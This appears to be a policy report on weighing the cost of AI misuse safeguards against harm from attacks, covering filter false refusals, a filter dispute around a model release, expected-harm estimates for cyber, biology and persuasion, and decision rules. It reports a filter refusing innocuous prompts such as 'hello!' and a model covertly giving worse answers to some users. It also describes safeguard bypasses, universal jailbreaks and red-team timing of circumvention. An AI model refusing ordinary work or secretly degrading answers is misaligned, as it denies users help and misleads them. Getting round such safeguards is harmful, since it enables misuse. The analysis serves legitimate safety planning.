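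All three tests cover biology only. They are little help in pricing filters for cyber or persuasion.

### Why rare misuse makes small error rates expensive

A filter with a low error rate can still block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because legitimate requests are so much more common. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

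| | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | 105 | 10.5 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 0.9% | 8.7% |

At the 1% error rate, more than 99 of every 100 blocked requests are legitimate, but the filter can still be worth having. If each false refusal costs the user $10, all 9,999 cost about $100,000, or $1,050 for each harmful request stopped. The filter is worth having if stopping a harmful request prevents more than $1,050 of harm on average. At the lower error rate, the threshold is $105.

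A developer deciding how strict to make the filter should compare the extra harm prevented with the extra cost, because the average cost can make a poor decision look reasonable. If the developer could catch 99% of harmful requests by accepting a 5% error rate, the filter would stop four more harmful requests and block 39,996 more legitimate ones. At $10 per blocked legitimate request, each extra harmful request stopped would cost about $100,000, while the average over the whole filter would be only about $5,000.

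The example overstates the filter's benefit because it treats each request as separate, when an attacker whose question is blocked can rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a filter still works much better if the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

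### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted cyber defenders under the name Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions and warned that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

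Complaints came within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected several. Mike Famulare, who studies disease at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter was triggered when his only input was "hello!" The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" triggered it. Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. According to Silicon Canals, journalists who tried the model had the same trouble when they asked what mitochondria are.

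These anecdotes show that the filter made absurd mistakes, but not how often it made them. The 5% figure doesn't measure the error rate either, because it includes sessions in which the filter was right.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. The company's tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a filter that could reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

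How much harm the filter did therefore depends on what the alternative was. If Anthropic would otherwise have delayed the release, biologists lost very little, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, and everyone else gained a better model. If Anthropic could have released the model safely with a narrower filter, biologists lost the whole difference between the two models. That difference may be large, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of its own drug-design work about ten times faster.

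The August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, so Anthropic was willing to allow most of what the original filter caught just two months later. The change mainly helped students, patients and clinicians. Fable 5 still refuses work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology.

Security workers waited longer for restrictions to ease. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version, reports that the cyber filter intervenes about 60% less often per session for users of the company's coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets the new version look for flaws in software. Requests to write code that exploits a flaw, or to test a network by attacking it, still go to a weaker model.

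Users also lost some trust, partly because of a restriction unrelated to biology or hacking. Anthropic had Fable 5 give worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling users, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The apology covered this hidden restriction, but the company separately promised to reduce the biology filter's mistakes. Users seem to mind a secret restriction far more than its share of traffic would suggest, and a developer can avoid that loss of trust by announcing what it blocks.

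The safeguards also made the model harder to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters diverted some of their questions. Some of these organisations withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks. Customers who had agreements against storing their data also objected, and Anthropic has since developed a system that leaves the data under customers' control.

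### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

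Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

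If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, and the suspension was clearly over-preparation. Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the requests worked because they were ordinary defensive ones, and that removing the model's ability to handle them would make it worse at fixing faults. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. Officials also had to act before anyone had finished testing, when a narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a broader one.

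Vetted US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, so programmers still faced disruption after the controls were lifted.

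Anthropic's account includes no estimate of the total cost. A rough estimate is the number of people who lost access, times the length of the suspension in days, times how much more Fable 5 was worth to them per day than the best model they could still use. If a million people each lost $1 a day for 18 days, the total would be $18 million. The number of people and the daily loss are invented, but a company with usage records could replace them with real figures.

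The calculation would leave out the effect on defenders. Companies using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks, and nobody can say which flaws they would have fixed. The calculation would also leave out the effect on other companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

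### The defence of strict filters

Defenders of strict filters accept that most blocked requests are harmless. They argue that the few harmful ones could contribute to a catastrophe, so stopping one of them may justify even thousands of false refusals. Anthropic gives this reasoning for Fable 5, and the arithmetic above supports it if the harm is large enough.

Intent is also hard to judge from a request. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as similar medical research.

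A deliberately wide filter also helps against people who try to get round it. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small weakness in the filter can then get these requests through before reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case.

The case for a strict filter is weaker when an attacker can use another model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of their 398 risky prompts, though they didn't test whether the answers were correct or useful. A strict filter can still keep people from abilities that only the most advanced model has. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that models with published weights are only about four months behind, so that protection may be brief. Once those models catch up, the filter may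 keep blocking honest users for little benefit.

### How well vetted access works

Vetted access, which lifts some restrictions for users the developer has checked, could spare professionals much of the burden of strict filters. So far the programmes have been narrow and slow to open. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said some biomedical researchers would get access to the model's full biology abilities "in the coming weeks". In August, it had enrolled its first participants, but biology and chemistry researchers in general still had to use its weaker models. When it released Fable 5.1, it expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon", and only a set of US organisations could use the less restricted version.

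In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. It limits the programme to select institutions that have a service agreement with the company.

Requiring an institutional account excludes people whose work may be legitimate. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan explains that the university has no institutional account and that researchers there pay for their own. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, has the same problem and suggests that OpenAI verify individuals through background checks, academic records and publications. People with complaints are the most likely to post on such a forum, so the discussion can't establish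 how common the problem is. It does suggest that the requirement most affects scientists at poorer institutions. Some posters say they will switch to other AI services, where OpenAI's safeguards won't apply.

Checking individuals would cost more and might let in more impostors. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a developer could look at how many qualified applicants it turns away, how long the others wait, and how often vetted users misuse the model. Anthropic's announcements include none of these figures. Without them, a planner can't assume that vetted access removes the drawbacks of a strict filter, and should count professionals who are still waiting as blocked by the filter.

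## Pricing the cost of being caught unprepared

A planner can compare the harm from attacks that better preparation would have stopped with the burdens of strict safeguards only if both are measured in the same units, usually dollars per year.

### The expected-harm formula

Expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives an example of ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, so the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

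To find what AI adds, the planner does the sum with and without AI and subtracts:

**Added harm = (attempts × chance of success × damage per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)**

AI can raise any of the three terms. Automation lets a gang attack more targets, better code makes each attack more likely to work, and a model that sorts stolen files can find the most valuable ones. If AI let the gangs in the example make 10% more attacks and raised their success rate to 8%, expected harm would rise by about $38 million, to about $141 million.

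An attack often depends on several steps, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. If an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance is 0.5%. Perfect advice on planning would raise it only to 1%, because the chance of carrying out the plan would still be 1%. Having alternative ways to complete a step raises the attacker's chance. Two independent ways of getting a material, each with a 10% chance, give a 19% chance that at least one works.

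The damage from each successful attack is easy to underestimate. The ransom in the example averages $165,000, about a fifth of the damage. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists disruption, legal fees and recovery among the other costs. A data breach at the credit firm Equifax led to at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements.

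The cost of under-preparation includes only the added harm that a stronger safeguard would have prevented. If AI adds $10 billion of harm a year and the missing safeguard would have stopped 30% of it, that cost is $3 billion a year.

### How long the gap lasts and what can be undone

The formula gives harm per year, so the planner also has to estimate how long the safeguards will stay too weak and how much of the damage people can repair. A rough total is:

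**Cost of under-preparation = avoidable harm per year × years until the gap closes × share of the damage that nobody can undo**

If avoidable harm runs at $3 billion a year, the gap lasts six months, and a fifth of the damage is repaired, the cost is $1.2 billion. A five-year gap would cost $12 billion.

In the Volt Typhoon campaign, attackers linked to the Chinese state stayed inside some American networks for up to five years before anyone found them.

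Even when defenders know about a flaw, they need time to fix it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) expects AI that finds and exploits flaws to raise that risk for two weeks to three months. AI can speed up writing a patch much more than installing it. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI.

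The length of the gap also depends on who is deciding. Halstead and Righetti suggest that a developer setting its thresholds should count only 6 to 12 months of harm, because by then models with published weights will have caught up and attackers can switch to them. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines should count harm over a much longer period, since vaccines protect people whichever model an attacker used.

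Even within one attack, people can undo some kinds of damage but not others. A hospital with backups can restore its files, but it can't make stolen patient records private again. Insurance only shifts the loss from the victim to the insurer.

### The baseline for cybercrime

A forecast that AI will raise cybercrime by 10% is of little use to someone who doesn't know how much cybercrime there is. Published estimates of the damage range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 of these estimates and gives a new one of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

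About $200 billion of the cost falls on businesses and public bodies. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those had a bad outcome, such as stolen money, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged across all British businesses, including those that weren't attacked, this is $726 each. The researchers tripled that figure to allow for other incidents, though they admit the multiplier is a guess, and then scaled it up to the whole British economy and the world.

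Individuals lose another $200 billion, an estimate scaled up from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The survey asked about six crimes, which the researchers took to be 30% of cybercrime against individuals. They also say this share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% instead would raise the estimate to about $445 billion.

The remaining $100 billion is spending on protection, which is a cost of preparing, so a planner estimating the cost of weak safeguards should leave it out.

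The total also omits stolen trade secrets, lost trust in online services, and the suffering of people trafficked to work in scam centres. Lukosiute and colleagues think these harms may exceed everything they counted.

If the estimate is right, a 2% rise in cybercrime would cost $10 billion a year and a 20% rise $100 billion, which some companies treat as severe harm. But the total is too uncertain for anyone to detect even a 20% rise in it. The researchers suggest looking for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people scam operations employ.

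### How much AI might add to cybercrime

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if it were open to the public. For password phishing, they assumed that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI, that AI would add 20% more, that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000. The added harm comes to $19.2 billion.

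| Kind of attack | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including on infrastructure | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | **$67.9 billion** |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them (1 divided by 67.9).

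Most of the total comes from crimes that need little skill. About $50 billion would remain even if the model could never complete a whole network intrusion, the ability that defines the proposed cyber threshold. If these numbers are roughly right, a developer that strengthens its safeguards only when a model reaches that threshold will miss most of the added harm.

But the numbers may be far off. The researchers describe all their inputs as their own priors, or starting assumptions, and chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. If global cybercrime is really $100 billion, the added harm falls to $13.6 billion and the access target loosens to about 7%. If it is $1 trillion, the added harm rises to $135.8 billion and the target tightens to 0.7%.

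The $18 billion estimate for large companies is especially doubtful. It assumes that 60% of the extra attacks succeed, because that was the newer Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each step of an attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the estimate to about $2.5 billion.

They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill crime, the total would be $43.1 billion.

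Their firmest conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, whichever baseline they use. They took the $1 billion threshold from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, but their figure is the total from many small crimes. A total above $1 billion therefore doesn't imply a catastrophe of the kind the law describes.

Another forecast also points to tens of billions of dollars a year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly, the median expert expected $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause.

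The $24 billion difference covers only losses that victims report in the United States, so the worldwide difference would probably be larger. The forecasters presumably allowed for the safeguards they expected, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of having no safeguards.

### Rare, very large cyberattacks

Yearly averages hide the chance of a single enormous attack. Halstead and Righetti studied worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focused on those that destroy or lock data. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. The researchers think either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage without such luck.

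In their report, the researchers consider a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare, powerful attack code that such worms need, and the model's weights are public. Using their risk model, they estimate an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year. In a survey, the median expert's probability of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%. Superforecasters reached only 15%. The survey had just 17 to 21 respondents in each round, so it is a rough guide at best.

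An attack on the power grid could also cause $100 billion in damage, according to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, but only by cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The report concludes that this scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards designed specifically for it. AI that let low-skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere, and the most capable states may already be able to cause one but refrain for fear of retaliation. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks much easier and may be a better basis for a threshold.

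### Biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biology but decline to put a number on the result. Cyber researchers can compare their assumptions with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. The number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would all be guesses that researchers could not check against data.

Expert forecasts offer a rough substitute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The extra 1.2 percentage points come to 1,200 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year there would be no such deaths.

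Governments put a dollar value on preventing deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $14,200 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses based on 2025 prices. At that value, 1,200 deaths a year come to about $17 billion.

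Other agencies have used similar values. Houser and Sunstein (2024) say in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* that the Department of Homeland Security followed the Transportation Department's guidance. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) criticises the Environmental Protection Agency for no longer counting lives saved when it evaluates air-pollution rules. The agency's earlier value of about $11.7 million would make the biology figure $14 billion.

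The result depends much more on how far AI raises the risk and how many people the epidemic kills:

| Increase in yearly risk | Deaths in the epidemic | Expected deaths per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 100,000 | 120 | $1.7 billion |
| 1.2 points | 100,000 | 1,200 | $17 billion |
| 0.12 points | 10 million | 12,000 | $170 billion |
| 1.2 points | 10 million | 120,000 | $1.7 trillion |

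The smaller increase is quite plausible, since a later panel still put the risk at 0.3%. These probabilities are harder to justify for the larger epidemic, because one that kills 10 million people is surely less likely than one that kills 100,000. If it were a hundred times less likely, expected deaths would be the same for both. But the calculation leaves out illness and economic disruption, which would be enormous in a pandemic.

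Only part of this harm is avoidable. In the scenario where AI helps non-experts make influenza virus, protected models and mandatory DNA screening lowered the experts' risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. Failing to adopt both would therefore mean 850 more expected deaths a year, valued at about $12 billion.

### Why persuasion is so hard to price

The formula gives no usable figure for persuasion because researchers don't agree on what to put into it. They could count fake accounts or posts as attempts, but success might mean that someone read a post, believed it, or voted differently, and none of these has an accepted price. Ordinary political campaigns also change votes, so a planner would have to decide which changes are harmful.

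Even an exact count of changed votes wouldn't be enough to determine the damage, which also depends on how close the election is. Suppose an operation makes 1,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, which shifts the margin by 2,000 votes. That could put a different party in power for years if the election would otherwise be decided by 500 votes, but it wouldn't change the result if the margin were 50,000.

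People have priced or counted parts of the problem. The cybercrime estimates include money that victims lose to scams, which often depend on persuasive lies, but Lukosiute and colleagues left out the loss of public trust. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists threats to information integrity among the risks that have already become real pressures. It draws on incident records, which help show that something is happening but don't measure the damage.

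Forecasts about democracy come closer to the harm people fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But those who expected more authoritarian states mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, so a planner can learn little about covert persuasion from the forecast.

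Putting a single price on being caught unprepared may be the wrong goal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that one risk can involve many interacting scenarios, and warns against settling too early on a simplified score. For AI persuasion, a planner could instead track several measures, such as how many people covert campaigns reach, how long changes of opinion last, and how much people trust true reports.

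People have more time to respond to slow harm but less reason to. Halstead and Righetti note that major worm attacks were common until about 2005 and declined after defenders responded by improving security. A gradual loss of trust caused by fake accounts may never produce an event that prompts such a response. By the time the loss appears in surveys, many other causes will have contributed to it, and removing the accounts won't restore trust.

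### Comparing the domains

| Domain | Estimated size | How soon people notice | What people can undo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, plus rare attacks of $10 billion or more | At once for ransomware, up to years for spying | Much of the damage to systems, but not leaks of private data | Fair for total cybercrime, weak for AI's share |
| **Biology** | $1.7 billion to $1.7 trillion a year under the assumptions above | After people fall ill, when the disease may already have spread | Almost nothing, once people have died | Expert judgement, with no comparable attack to check it against |
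| **Persuasion** | No reliable figure | Slowly, if at all | Some opinions change back, but an election result usually stands | Weakest for actual harm |

The dollar figures for cyber and biological misuse look comparable, but the harms follow very different patterns. Cybercrime does some damage every day, so defenders can learn from it and adjust. Most of the expected harm from biological misuse comes from an event that probably won't happen in any given year but would be irreversible if it did. Two domains with the same average yearly harm could therefore justify different amounts of preparation.

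### Does under-preparation always cost more?

Under-preparing for the worst attacks is usually a more serious mistake than over-preparing, because an attack can kill people while an unneeded safeguard only wastes money. But a planner has to multiply the harm from the worst case by its probability, and safeguards cost many people money every year.

The lowest estimate for biology in the table is $1.7 billion a year, or $1.70 per user across a billion AI users. Safeguards that cost the average user more than this in fees and blocked work would cost more than the deaths they prevented, even if they removed all the added risk. With the original forecast, the limit is $17 per user. Whether under-preparation is the costlier mistake therefore depends on estimates that differ by a factor of ten among experts.

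In cyber, estimates of the cost of being unprepared can mislead by counting harm and ignoring benefits. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a forum post, illustrates the problem. If cybercrime costs more than $1 trillion a year, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive does over $10 billion of damage. Counting only that damage would justify banning most useful improvements to software, but governments allow them because better software also helps everyone else, including the people who defend networks. A restriction on AI that slows defenders more than attackers could increase the damage from cybercrime.

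The claim is strongest when the harm is large and irreversible and attackers have no other model to use. For an epidemic that kills 10 million people, with the full 1.2-point increase in risk, safeguards that removed the danger would be worth having at up to $1,700 a year for the average user.

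## Setting the level of preparation in one domain

A planner who has estimated how much harm each kind of mistake would do can work out how likely a danger must be to justify a safeguard. The calculation is simplest for a safeguard that a government or developer either adopts or doesn't, such as a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

### Safeguards that are either on or off

Whether to adopt a safeguard depends on four numbers. The safeguard's cost, including blocked work and delays, is C. The probability that the danger is real is p. If it is real, society loses L without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents a share e of that loss.

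Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the planner pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The safeguard is worth adopting if C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to C < peL. Dividing both sides by eL gives the rule:

**Adopt the safeguard if p > C/(eL)**

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it for decisions such as whether a farmer should protect a crop against a possible frost.

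Suppose the danger is that AI can help non-experts make influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.25%. That increase means 950 extra expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, L is about $13.5 billion a year. Protected models and mandatory DNA screening would prevent 850 of those deaths, so e is about 0.9. If these safeguards cost $3 billion a year (an invented figure), they are worth adopting when the chance that AI can give such help is above 25%.

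In this example, p is the chance that AI has the ability, and L already accounts for the rarity of epidemics. A planner who entered 1.25% for p would count that rarity twice and reject a safeguard that may well be worth having.

Comparing a safeguard only with doing nothing is also a mistake, because a less expensive version may be the better choice. Suppose a basic version costs $0.5 billion and prevents 60% of the loss. Upgrading to the full version costs another $2.5 billion and prevents another 30% of the loss, so the upgrade is worth it only if p is above 62%. At a p of 40%, the full version is better than doing nothing, but the basic version is better still. Its cost plus the remaining expected loss is $2.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for the full version.

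### Safeguards that come in degrees

Developers can usually choose how strict to make a filter or how many people to hire to watch for misuse, so they have to decide how much growth in AI capability to prepare for. Inventory theory, the study of how much stock to hold, covers the same problem using the example of a newspaper seller. The seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come, loses money on every unsold paper, and misses a profit on every customer who finds none left.

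Suppose a developer has prepared for Q doublings of ability and is considering a little more. If ability grows beyond Q, the extra preparation avoids a shortfall that costs U per doubling. If it doesn't, the extra preparation wastes O per doubling. Let F(Q) be the forecast chance that growth will be Q or less. More preparation is worth having as long as (1 − F(Q)) × U is greater than F(Q) × O, so the developer should stop where the two are equal:

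**F(Q) = U/(U + O)**

This is the newsvendor rule, and its right-hand side is called the critical ratio. If a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess, the ratio is 0.9, so the developer should prepare for the level that growth has a 90% chance of staying below.

Suppose forecasters expect hacking ability to double twice in the next year. Their forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one doubling, so it puts about two-thirds of the probability between one and three doublings. This is realistic, since the two trends AISI estimated in November 2025 and February 2026 work out at 1.5 and 2.6 doublings a year.

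| Cost of under- to over-preparation | Critical ratio | Doublings to prepare for | The same if the standard deviation is really 2 | Extra expected cost of wrongly assuming 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 0.99 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 171% |
| 9:1 | 0.90 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 26% |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | None |
| 1:3 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 6% |

At a ratio of 9:1, where under-preparing does nine times as much harm as over-preparing, the developer should prepare for ability to grow nearly tenfold, even though the central forecast is fourfold. A ratio such as 1:3 suits cases where the harm from misuse is slow and easy to undo but the safeguard blocks a lot of valuable work.

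Overconfidence raises expected costs most when the costs of under- and over-preparing are most unequal. If they are equal, it does no damage, because the best choice is to prepare for the middle of the forecast, which is the same however wide the range. If under-preparing costs nine times as much as over-preparing, a developer that wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 1 thinks it has a 10% chance of being under-prepared, when the real chance is 26%. At 99:1, the same mistake makes its expected costs 2.7 times what they would be with the correct standard deviation.

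Exaggerating the uncertainty also causes losses. At a ratio of 9:1, a developer that assumes a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 loses almost as much as one that makes the opposite mistake. Overconfidence becomes clearly worse only at more extreme ratios, causing more than four times as much loss at 99:1. Planners should therefore base the range on their record of past errors instead of widening it to be safe.

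The rule assumes that each doubling of shortfall does the same damage. If a large shortfall is disproportionately harmful, for example because attacks start to overwhelm emergency services, the developer should prepare for more than the level given in the table. The same is true if large surprises are more common than a normal distribution implies.

The right level of preparation also depends on whose losses the planner counts. Suppose the ratio for society is 9:1, but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from attacks and half the burden of excess safeguards. The developer's ratio is then 1.8:1, so the developer would prepare for 2.4 doublings, while society would want it to prepare for 3.3.

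### Estimating how much a safeguard prevents

The share of the loss a safeguard prevents, e, is hard to observe because nobody sees the attacks that people gave up on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, uses the time people need to get round a developer's safeguards to estimate how much those safeguards reduce risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use.

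In this method, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers a path to large-scale harm. A red team, meaning people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get answers, and the developer records how long this takes. Whenever the developer would have banned a red team member, it leaves the account open and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

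A mathematical model then turns the delay into risk. People who spend longer on an attempt are more likely to succeed, but safeguards use up some of their time. Suppose an attacker could work through r requests at a rate of Q a week with an unguarded model, and needs E(r) extra weeks to get round the safeguards. The two chances of success are then related as follows:

**Chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks**

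The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but later, and many people will have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues average the chance of success over how long different people are willing to keep trying, then calculate expected harm with no AI model, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one. A planner can use the three results to find e:

**e = (harm with unguarded model − harm with guarded model) / (harm with unguarded model − harm with no model)**

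Suppose an attacker's chance of success rises by 0.5 percentage points for each week of work with an unguarded model, and by 0.1 points for each week with no model. If getting round the safeguards takes another week and a half for every week of work, an attacker using the guarded model gains 0.5 points every 2.5 weeks, or 0.2 a week. After ten weeks, the chance of success is 5% with the unguarded model, 2% with the guarded one and 1% with no model. The safeguards remove three of the four points that the model would have added, so e is 75%.

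The method can also cover measures outside the AI model. A vaccine reduces the damage from a successful attack, while DNA screening reduces the chance of success, and the planner can adjust those estimates directly. Red teams can't test a new liability law, so estimates for legal measures must rely on judgement. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed experts about such measures.

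Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It describes novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so it fits someone struggling to grow a virus much better than a skilled hacking group. The researchers also say the method is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. A propagandist who needs only one batch of convincing posts would be one example.

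The safety case is also deliberately pessimistic, for example in using a red team more skilled than the average novice. That makes sense when a developer is deciding whether a model is safe to release. But in the cost-loss rule, a pessimistically low value of e raises the threshold C/(eL) and can make a good safeguard look like a waste of money. Planners who use the rule need the most likely value of e, with a range around it.

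The value of e also changes after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that people will find new ways round the safeguards, and that more people will be looking. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question, which would bring e close to zero. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that risk took three months to reach the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. At least with their example numbers, a developer that could respond within a month would be quick enough.

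Rival models weaken safeguards more gradually. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so more and more people can afford it. If a filter prevents 75% of the harm for four months and none after that because attackers have switched to another model, its average e over the year is 25%. The danger would then have to be three times as likely to justify the same yearly cost.

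### Break-even analysis

Planners often have a rough idea of C and e but no estimate of p that others will accept. They can use break-even analysis to work out how high p would have to be to justify the safeguard, then judge whether p is plausibly that high. People who put the chance of a danger at 5% and 50% can agree on a safeguard that breaks even at 2%, because both estimates are above that threshold.

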